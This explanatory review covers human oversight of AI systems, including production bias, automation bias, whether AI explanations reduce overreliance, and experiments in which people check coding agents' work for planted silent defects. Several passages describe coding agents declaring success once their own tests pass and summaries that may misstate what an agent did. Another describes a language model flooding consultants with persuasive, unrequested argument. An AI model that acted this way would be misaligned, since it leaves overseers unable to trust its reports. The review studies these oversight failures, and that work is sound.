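# Task completion over understanding in the supervision of AI, and the effects of time pressure, multitasking and many agents

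## What does it mean to finish a task without engaging with the AI?

A person supervising an AI system can pay attention to whether the task gets finished, how the system did it, or both. Since the 1980s, researchers studying office computing, aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms have described people who watch for the finished result and think little about how the machine produced it. The same pattern now matters for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves and return to the person with results or requests. Much of the work of using an agent is deciding whether to accept what it returns.

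Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that uses a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges to total what each member of a club owes. The agent writes the function, the supplied tests pass, and the programmer hands the code on. The next day, a colleague asks what the code does with refunds, and the programmer cannot say. The code skips them, so for a member who paid 50 dollars and got 50 dollars back, it returns 50 instead of zero. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted this fault in one of the experimental tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, and three of the twelve people who received it did not fix it.

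The programmer in the example has a task-completion focus, which is a tendency to attend to finishing the task rather than to how and why the AI acted as it did. The programmer lacks cognitive engagement, which means thinking about the content of the AI's output, actions or reasons. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, took the term from research on learning, where it describes students who put effort into understanding a topic. They used it to separate people who just follow an AI's recommendation from people who examine it and compare it with what they already know. An engaged person should be able to reject advice that conflicts with their own knowledge, and should also learn from sound advice. A good result does not prove that someone engaged. When Gajos and Mamykina gave people a recommendation with an explanation, the participants made better decisions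 but learned nothing measurable.

People can also be busy without being engaged. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described long sessions in which the follow-ups amounted to "yes", "no" or a complaint that something had not worked. In such sessions, the interviewee said, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving" so long as it reaches the goal. Industrial plants had the same problem much earlier. A classic way to keep operators attentive to an automated process is to make them copy readings into a log, but Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

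People can finish a task without engaging with the AI even when they distrust it, so too much trust is not the only explanation. Sonar's 2026 State of Code Developer Survey, which covered more than 1,100 professional developers, found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code but only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking software, so it has a commercial interest in that gap, and "not fully" covers everything from mild doubt to deep suspicion. Still, if both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 48% of these developers had doubts about the code and sometimes committed it without verifying it. Conversely, a student may trust an agent completely and still read every line it writes in order to learn.

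Laziness is also a poor description, because someone focused on completing the task may be working as hard as they can. They may go through ten rounds of prompts, rerun the tests after each one, and move two other jobs along while the agent works, with all of that effort going into finishing the task.

Skill is separate from engagement. A beginner can study the billing function line by line and still miss that the refunds drop out, while an expert who could spot the fault in seconds may never open the file. More training in programming would help the beginner but probably do little for the expert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that even experienced developers who oversee coding agents assume code is correct once it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single parts of a program.

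### Production bias

The idea is older than AI assistants. In *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, then researchers at IBM, gave the name "production bias" to users' preference for getting work done over learning how the system works. Users' "paramount goal is throughput", they wrote. They were trying to explain why people had so much trouble learning to use computers and why their skill then levelled off at a mediocre standard. Much of their material came from studies of people learning word processors. New users skipped the manual and started on their letters. Once they had found a way to do a job, they kept to it, even when the program offered a much faster one.

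Carroll and Rosson called this a paradox because people who care only about output end up producing less of it than they could. Suppose a typist often has to change a client's name throughout a long document, which takes ten minutes by hand. Learning the search-and-replace command would take half an hour, and the typist would make up that time by the third document or soon after. But the typist has a letter due at noon and can't spare half an hour today, and tomorrow there will be another letter. The figures in this example are invented, but the pattern it illustrates is Carroll and Rosson's.

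Carroll and Rosson did not think that better design would make the problem go away. Reading even a better manual takes time away from the user's work. They also thought that the drive for output helped learners by giving them a definite goal and the reward of finished work, so suppressing it might lead users to learn even less. Designers could therefore only trade some immediate output for some learning, or the other way round.

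The pattern also appears with generative AI. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) describes creative workers who skipped tutorials for image generators because they wanted to keep their momentum and continue making things, which the paper identifies as production bias. It also found that these users wanted to protect their creative autonomy, which following someone else's instructions reduced. The older software studies did not highlight this motive.

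Carroll and Rosson's paradox applies only in part to supervising an agent. Their users neglected to learn the tool, but they did the work themselves and could see the letter on the page. A supervisor who skips over an agent's actions loses sight of the work itself. The benefit of paying attention is also less certain. Learning search-and-replace saves time on every later document, whereas an hour spent studying how an agent built one billing function may save nothing if the function was right all along. Researchers disagree about whether a supervisor's tendency to skip such details should be called a bias.

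### Overreliance, complacency and automation bias

Automation researchers have terms for the problems that arise when people work with machines that decide or act for them, but writers sometimes use these terms interchangeably.

Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes a broader definition, under which people over-rely whenever they depend on an AI without adequate verification. By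 that definition, the doctor over-relies even if the diagnosis is right. The narrower definition is easier to use in experiments, because researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. For example, a control-room operator is complacent if the procedure requires checking a tank's temperature every ten minutes but the operator checks once an hour because the automatic controller has worked well for months. The standard matters because an operator who does check every ten minutes can still miss a fault that lasts only two minutes, and that operator is unlucky rather than complacent.

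Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing information oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a warning system signals a fire, without checking the other instruments, which would have shown that the engine was healthy. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as unrelated, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model to explain them.

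In all three cases, a focus on completing the task could explain why the person stops thinking once the task can move on. The pilot can take the next step using the warning alone, and searching for more information would delay it. The operator checks a steady temperature less often over time because checking it doesn't finish anything. The doctor has a diagnosis to enter and a full waiting room, so they accept the AI's answer, which is overreliance if the answer is wrong.

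People can make the same errors for other reasons, however, so an error count is only indirect evidence of where their attention was. A doctor may study the AI's reasoning carefully and still be convinced by a bad argument. An operator may have reached the limits of human attention. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. When the AI is right, a focus on task completion does not show up in the error count.

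### Advice, finished work and monitoring

Studies on this subject put people in different positions. In much of the research on AI-assisted decisions, a person makes one choice with one piece of advice. Gajos and Mamykina showed participants two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre, while a simulated "Meal Assistant" suggested an answer and gave a short explanation. The options are on the screen and the advice takes a few seconds to read. Engaging with the advice means weighing the explanation against what one knows about avocados or soy beans.

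Reviewing one agent's finished work is less structured. The billing function arrives complete, and the reviewer has to think of refunds without any prompt on the screen, then either read the code with refunds in mind or build a test in which the same member has a charge and an equal refund. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the overseer of an older predictive system had a single output to judge, such as a risk score, whereas an agent generates intermediate actions and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They stress that the overseer is now usually the user. The same person wants the task done and is supposed to make sure it is done well, which makes it easy to focus on finishing the task rather than checking it.

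Pilots and plant operators watch several automated systems while doing other work, as does a developer who writes an email while four agents run. A person in this position may never look at the fault. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. The main thing to explain in these settings is where and when people look, because thinking hard about one screen doesn't help them notice a failure on another.

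A result from one of these settings is therefore only a hypothesis about the others. People can easily commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's when the question is about two meals. Nobody could do this for every variable in a chemical plant, and a developer who first wrote the whole function by hand would have no use for the agent. Counting how often a pilot looks at a gauge is a reasonable way to measure monitoring, but the same measure would overstate the engagement of a reviewer who stares at a page of code for ten minutes without working out what it does.

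### Silent defects

Focusing on task completion would do little harm if AI failures were always visible. A crash or a failed test stops even a supervisor who cares only about finishing, because the task is visibly unfinished. A silent defect, which is a fault in the AI's work that no failed test, error message or other visible signal reveals, gives that supervisor no reason to stop. Someone who has not followed what the AI did will deal with a crash but miss a silent defect, unless they happen to find it by luck.

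Bainbridge described how an automatic controller in an industrial plant can hide a failure by correcting for it. If a tank springs a leak, for example, the controller keeps opening the inlet valve further to hold the level, and the operator's display shows a steady level until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Code written by AI often fails without producing an error. *TinyMonOS* (2026) documents an operating system written entirely by an AI agent, and the full transcript of the work contains 113 defects in the system itself. Forty of them showed up at build time, mostly because the compiler rejected the code. Another 45 were silent, meaning the defective component produced no compiler error, assembler warning or processor exception. In one case, a multiplication instruction lost one of the numbers it should have multiplied. As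 a result, the code that wrote values into arrays and the code that read them back used the same wrong position, so the two errors cancelled and everything appeared to work. Faults like that surfaced only when the data passed into code the agent had not written, or when a check compared it with a value computed independently. This is one project, and checks eventually found these defects, so the count gives some indication of how often faults are silent but doesn't measure how many a human reviewer would have caught.

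An agent's own signal of success gives a supervisor little protection against errors. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build a program in stages, found that agents stop when their own tests pass, although passing those tests is a poor predictor of the result on a hidden set. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. The models tested included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem is not limited to weaker systems. A supervisor who considers the task finished when the agent's tests pass accepts whatever errors the agent missed.

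Ordinary chatbot conversations show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used language models to label ChatGPT transcripts from 2023 to 2025 for the user's fluency with AI and for signs of failure. Their main comparisons use about 21,000 of these transcripts. The most fluent users went back and forth with the AI and questioned its answers. About 64% of their conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. The least fluent users mostly accepted its answers. Only 24% of their conversations contained a failure, but just 12% of those failures were visible. In nearly all the rest, the conversation seemed to end well but missed what the user wanted.

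These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of engagement. The labelling model rated users as fluent partly for questioning the AI, and a user's objection also helps make a failure visible in a transcript, so part of the association comes from how fluency and visible failures were measured. Fluent users also brought harder tasks, which would raise their failure rate however they engaged with the AI. Still, the failures in the passive users' conversations were plain enough for a language model to find afterwards, and most of those users gave no sign of having noticed them.

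## Do people use the reasons an AI gives them?

An obvious way to help people catch an AI's mistakes is to have the AI give its reasons. Suppose an AI labels a mole malignant, and its explanation shows that it based the label on a ruler next to the mole in the photograph. A doctor who reads the explanation has good reason to ignore the label. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes this as the original hope of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to the people who use them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, 85% of businesses think transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust.

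An explanation can help a person catch wrong AI advice only if they read it, judge whether it is sound, and change their decision if it isn't. Most experiments measure only the final decision. Researchers give one person a series of decisions with AI advice, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often the person accepts it with and without an explanation.

### Explanations and wrong advice

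In early studies, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, people who received AI advice with explanations decided more accurately than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in this evidence. In every study they tabulated, the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the pair 75%. When the AI is so much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their scores, whether or not they have thought about its reasons.

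For a question with two possible answers, the size of this effect depends partly on *p*, the share of the AI's recommendations that are right. If an explanation makes people follow right recommendations *a* percentage points more often and wrong ones *b* points more often, their accuracy changes by *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*. If the AI is right 87% of the time and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong recommendations 10 points more often, accuracy rises by 7.4 points, even if the explanation is nonsense.

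Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as the people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive, or to answer logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For law questions, it was a short written argument. Participants judging reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

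The AI's advice helped people, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their average accuracy. On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone and 89% right with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its answer, they got 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. On both beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

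With an AI that is right 84% of the time, those effects cancel only if the explanation increases acceptance of wrong advice about five times as much as acceptance of right advice. People probably accept most right advice anyway, so an explanation has much more room to increase acceptance when the advice is wrong. This may account for the difference even if explanations are no more persuasive when they are wrong.

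Bad explanations were another possible cause, and participants in a pilot study had asked for better ones. So one of the researchers picked out the most telling phrases in each review by hand, but accuracy still did not improve significantly. The team also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But doubting the AI's answer helps only if people can then find the right one, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

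The book reviews were an exception, with explanations of the AI's answer raising accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could see most of the AI's mistakes on books for themselves and learned from them to rely on it less. These participants were also the most likely to report ignoring the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) also found that explanations can reduce overreliance, so adding explanations often increases reliance on wrong advice but doesn't always do so.

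People's sense of being helped was a poor guide to their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights, with both sides shown in doubtful cases, called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Why the reasons may go unread

Buçinca and colleagues attribute such results to the effort of reading an explanation. They start from dual-process theory, a psychological theory that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and only occasionally switch to slow analysis, because it takes more effort.

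To use an AI's explanations properly, someone with fifty reviews to label has to read the highlighted words in each review, ask whether they support the AI's answer, search the rest of the review for evidence against it, and then decide. That can take nearly as much work as judging the review without help. It is much easier to form one opinion of the AI, such as "it's usually right", and apply it to every case. The explanation can still influence the decision, because a system that gives reasons seems more competent than one that just gives answers. But bad reasons then have as much influence as good ones, because the person is responding to the presence of an explanation.

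This account fits the results from the beer reviews and the law questions, but Buçinca and colleagues proposed it to explain findings like these, so those findings can't also test it. Their own experiment, with 199 people, gives the account some support, since interfaces designed to make people think reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But they didn't observe their participants' reasoning directly.

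In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time when it came without an explanation, 62.5% when the explanation listed the features behind the advice, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. So the form of the explanation matters, not merely its presence. Perhaps a forecast of what will happen does more to make an AI look competent than a list of features does. People may also have read the forecasts and found them convincing, which would be a kind of engagement, though it led them to the wrong answer.

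Accuracy scores cannot settle which of these happened.

### Learning as a test of engagement

Gajos and Mamykina got around this problem by testing what people had learned. Suppose the simulated assistant picks the meal with chickpeas as the one higher in fibre and explains that chickpeas are rich in fibre. Someone who reads the explanation and compares it with what they believed about chickpeas has a fair chance of remembering it. Someone who just clicks on the recommended meal also answers correctly, but doesn't need to take in the explanation and so is less likely to do better on a later question about chickpeas. Psychologists call learning of this kind incidental, because it happens while the person is trying to do something else.

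Incidental learning is a good test of engagement because, unlike an error count, it works even when the AI is right. It is also hard to fake by looking busy. An absence of learning suggests shallow reading but doesn't prove it, because a person may think carefully about an explanation and then forget it, or may already have known the fact.

Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments that differed in what people saw and when. In the first, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They made better decisions than people who had no help, but they did not learn. In the second, people chose for themselves, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. Their decisions also improved, but again they did not learn, even though the AI's disagreement might have been expected to interest them in its reasons.

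In the third experiment, the researchers removed the recommendation and showed participants only the explanation, such as a fact about an ingredient. Participants had to work out for themselves which meal it favoured. This time they made better decisions and also learned. Gajos and Mamykina interpret this to mean that people had to think about the explanation because they could not answer without it.

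The comparison shows that people could understand the explanations and learn from them, since they did so when an explanation was the only help they got. When they also got an answer, they could finish the question without using the explanation. This is close to what a focus on task completion would predict, and it is the most direct evidence in this literature that people fail to engage with reasons they can understand. But the explanations covered small facts about food, and an explanation of a complicated decision may teach people less that they can apply to the next one.

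### Written reasons from language models

All of these experiments predate current AI systems. The explanations they tested were highlighted words, lists of features or short texts that the researchers had prepared. A language model can write a fluent paragraph for each case, which is easier to read and may be easier to check. The paragraph may also be more convincing than it should be, because a model can produce a plausible justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

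Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and had to say whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. All but one group also saw a written explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it.

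The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. When the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that reliance on the wrong ones had risen at least as much as reliance on the right ones. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main results, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found with much simpler explanations.

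Surprisingly, the extremely persuasive texts in this experiment did not increase reliance as the neutral ones did, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. People who saw the persuasive texts also took much longer to decide, even though the clock started only after the whole explanation had appeared, and the extra time did not make them more accurate. A researcher who used reading time to measure engagement would have rated them the most engaged group.

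Readers may also understand a written explanation without using it. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues in which stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of how an AI had reached its prediction, but had no effect on whether they agreed with it. At least some participants must have read the stories, but they didn't use what they had understood when judging the prediction.

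*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question outside the laboratory. It took place at MIT Solve, an organisation that runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the study, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers and community members screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition, deciding whether each was good enough to go on to the next round. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

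Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. The rationale made little difference to how they responded to the AI on objective criteria, which concerned measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as the other evaluators. A plausible explanation is that evaluators can check a factual claim against the entry, so the rationale adds little, but they can't check a matter of judgement in the same way, so a well-written argument has more influence.

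Whether this deference did harm depends on whether the AI was right, and accounts of the study differ somewhat on that. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions and reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than human screening alone, with no further improvement from the rationales. A 2026 revision is more negative. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to go along with mistaken recommendations to reject, and less likely to overrule the AI when they should have. The researchers blame the rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

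All versions report that the rationales increased compliance, but that decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. "Mistaken" here means that an independent expert panel would have let the entry through. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

The study also recorded mouse movements and clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the AI had given them a rationale. Some people apparently used the reasons as a starting point for checking. But evaluators who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more because of that doubt.

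DHInsights (2026) reports a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction appeared to do more harm than good.

Recent work therefore supports the older finding that explanations often raise agreement without raising accuracy, but it used models that are now old. The innovation study used GPT-4, and Marusich and colleagues collected their explanations from GPT-4o in March 2025. They compared these explanations with the output of newer models and did not expect people to respond very differently. Even if people respond similarly, the formula above implies that extra agreement does less harm on average when the AI is right more often. But the remaining errors, which the person reading the explanation is there to catch,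 may be harder to spot.

Unlike a fixed explanation, a chatbot also lets people ask for more reasons, but it isn't clear that asking helps. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who tried to check a language model's business recommendations. The model responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested. Although the consultants were actively checking the model's recommendations, the volume of argument risked wearing down their own, possibly better, judgement.

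### Declining to look

In most of the studies so far, people saw the explanation whether they wanted it or not. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Chan of Harvard Business School made it optional. Participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 with the help of an AI that rated the borrowers' risk. They could find out why the AI considered one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Many chose not to, and they were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid.

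Effort cannot fully explain this, because an explanation takes as long to read whatever the bonus depends on. People who earned money from repayment had reason to follow the AI's ratings and to avoid learning anything that would make them uncomfortable about doing so. This suggests that rewarding supervisors for good results does not automatically make them interested in how the AI reaches those results. It may make them less interested if knowing the reasons could get them worse results.

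### From a single decision to supervision

Most of the people in these experiments had little to lose. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent around 17 seconds on each beer review and earned $3.35 on average per session. Misjudging a review lost them a few cents and harmed no one. Online workers also earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so the experiments may themselves encourage them to focus on finishing. A doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis might read the explanation with more care. The behavior of the MIT Solve evaluators, who were judging real projects, gives some reason to doubt this, but a wrong rejection would have hurt the applicants, not them.

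The experiments also gave participants advantages that the supervisor of an AI agent may lack. Bansal and colleagues, like Marusich and colleagues, told people after each answer whether it was correct, so anyone who trusted the AI too much could find out within seconds and adjust. A supervisor may not learn for months that an agent has left a hidden defect. A beer review and its highlighted words also fit on one screen, while an agent may give reasons for dozens of steps, some of which make sense only to someone who has followed the earlier ones.

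Finally, participants in these two experiments had no second task and no other agent waiting for a reply, so overload cannot explain why the explanations failed to help them. The experiments also do not show how much worse people would do while handling three other jobs, or whether someone who had to sign the work would have read to the end.

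## Do people who check an agent's work understand what it did?

Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people check an agent's finished work, a question the experiments on AI advice leave open. They interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, then recorded 36 people as they checked a coding agent's work.

### What users say about their own checking

In interviews, the researchers asked students and working professionals to recall times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. One reason was hurry, which an interviewee described as becoming "more mindless because I just need to get it done", even if the result was worse. Low stakes and a run of good results also led people to check less. One person examined the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another did not look at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

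One interviewee thought that agents made this worse. With a chatbot, a programmer copies the code over, sees it fail and goes back with the error, and each round gives some reason to think about the problem. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex does those rounds by itself. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) reports a similar change in an experiment with 24 developers, comparing a question-answering version of GitHub Copilot with an agent version. The agent cut average task time by 61.7%, but the code was not significantly more correct, and developers moved from working with the AI to passively supervising it. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in correctness in either direction.

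Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed were fully aware of what they were doing. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said they might not notice when they were really busy. Several realised only when something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

People cannot report lapses they never noticed, so interviews probably miss many. The interviewers also described the behaviour to participants before asking whether they recognised it, which makes agreement more likely. The interviews show that some users know this behaviour from their own experience, but not how often it leads to missed faults.

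### An experiment with planted faults

The experiment could measure that because the researchers had planted the faults. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, using a coding agent to write a single function in each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed in two. The code had to pass a set of supplied checks before participants could hand it over. The researchers told them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

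The conditions favored careful checking. Participants had one agent and one function at a time, no other task, and a warning not to rely on the supplied checks. They still fixed the silent defect in only 28 (39%) of the 71 cases with a usable result.

The billing function, which ignores refunds instead of subtracting them, shows why checking so often fails. The code gives the right answer in most situations, so a check finds the fault only if it includes a refund. With made-up amounts, three tests might go like this:

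| What the member's record contains | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Someone could run the first test repeatedly and learn nothing about refunds. The second test reflects more thought, because it covers a requirement that a programmer might well get wrong, but the faulty code passes it too. The agent might find the fault if asked to "check the code", but the person asking has no particular reason to expect that. Only the third test exposes the fault. Writing that test, or spotting the fault by reading the code, requires thinking about how a refund should affect the total.

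Participants did better on this fault than on any other. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times, but its code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. Only one participant in twelve fixed that. Perhaps reading "refund" in a task description already prompts people to test refunds, whereas they have to think of testing back-to-back classes themselves.

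### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages to the agent, their test code and the activity logs to work out how far each of the 71 cases got.

| What the participant did | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
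| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind, which brings the total to 28.

Only six of the 43 failures involved a participant who saw the compulsory checks pass and moved on. In 23 others, the participant did more but didn't target a particular risk. For example, they might rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to review its own work. One participant said afterwards, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. That can work, but an agent that handles refunds incorrectly may write a test that expects the same incorrect result, so the test passes.

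The remaining 14 failures came later. In five cases, participants tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. For example, a total of $50 looks reasonable to someone who runs the third billing test without first working out that the answer should be zero. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

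The most common problem was that people checked without a specific idea of what might be wrong. One participant who had a specific idea noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same. The participant tested this, and the code failed.

Some of the others may have thought hard and failed to come up with the right test, so this doesn't prove that they were all thinking only about finishing. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects: 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not measurably better at finding its faults than people who rarely did.

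### Feeling careful, looking busy and finding the fault

To interpret these results, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to get or weigh evidence beyond what the agent first gave them, such as reading the code or running another test. Effective oversight is evaluation that finds and corrects the fault. People can rate their own checking highly and do a lot of it without achieving effective oversight.

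Participants rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and chose 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed a silent defect. Their confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 in the first round of tasks, compared with 4.12 when they had not. A supervisor's confidence in code is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Sixteen participants caught one of their silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants who gave themselves higher ratings did not check more than those who gave themselves lower ones, so a manager could not use a team's ratings to tell who had reviewed their agents' work more carefully.

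Counting checks would be no better. Participants made an extra check in 92% of silent-defect cases but fixed the defect in fewer than half as many. They were as likely to make an extra check in the second round of tasks as in the first, yet the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions turned out, and one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. After that, more of their checks led them to the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain.

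Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This makes time on task look like a more promising measure, but some of the extra time went into fixing the defect after finding it. Tasks that took longer didn't have better results either. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where one of the twelve succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

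The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate, mouse movement and typing speed, but only pauses in typing were a reliable sign of who would find a defect. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing in the cases they resolved and 43% in the cases they did not. During the pauses, they may have been reading the code or thinking about what it should do. A keystroke log cannot confirm this, because it would look much the same for a user who was watching videos, as one interviewee did while Codex worked.

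Activity is thus a poor measure of engagement. A person who sends ten messages asking the agent to fix whatever is broken looks busier than one who spends two minutes looking at the refund requirement and then runs a single test, but may be less engaged with the work.

People can oversee an agent effectively without understanding much of what it did. A participant could run the third billing test, see the wrong total and tell the agent to correct it without reading any of the code. They would know that the function had mishandled refunds but not how it worked. One participant said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." The experiment measured whether people found faults. If it had also tested whether they could explain the code afterwards, the share who understood what the agent did might have been lower than 39%. Effective oversight also can't be scored when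 the code has no fault to find.

Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were short and the defects were planted. The chance of catching a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is an average for these six defects, and six others could have given a very different figure. One participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes. Defects are easier to miss in real projects because there is more code, but people also know their own projects better and have to live with the consequences. The experiment is better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it fails at work. It also weakly suggests, based on very few people, that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

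### How experienced developers check agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs, most of them every day. The developers put much of their effort into preparation. Before the agent started, they wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, broke large jobs into small ones and worked out a plan with it. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent work, and those who looked at its log or reasoning usually just glanced at it. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between," referring to the steps between the request and the result.

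The developers took shortcuts in their reviews. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, so they could read a page of plan instead of much longer code. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, a habit Mitchell and colleagues warn about. The developers also skimmed function names and the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd.

The billing function could pass all of these checks even if it handled refunds wrongly. The plan might say that refunds reduce the member's total, the tests might cover only approved and cancelled charges, and the summary might say that the function now handles all three kinds of record. A reviewer who had read the plan, run the tests and skimmed the summary would feel that they knew what the agent had done, but they would know only what it had planned to do.

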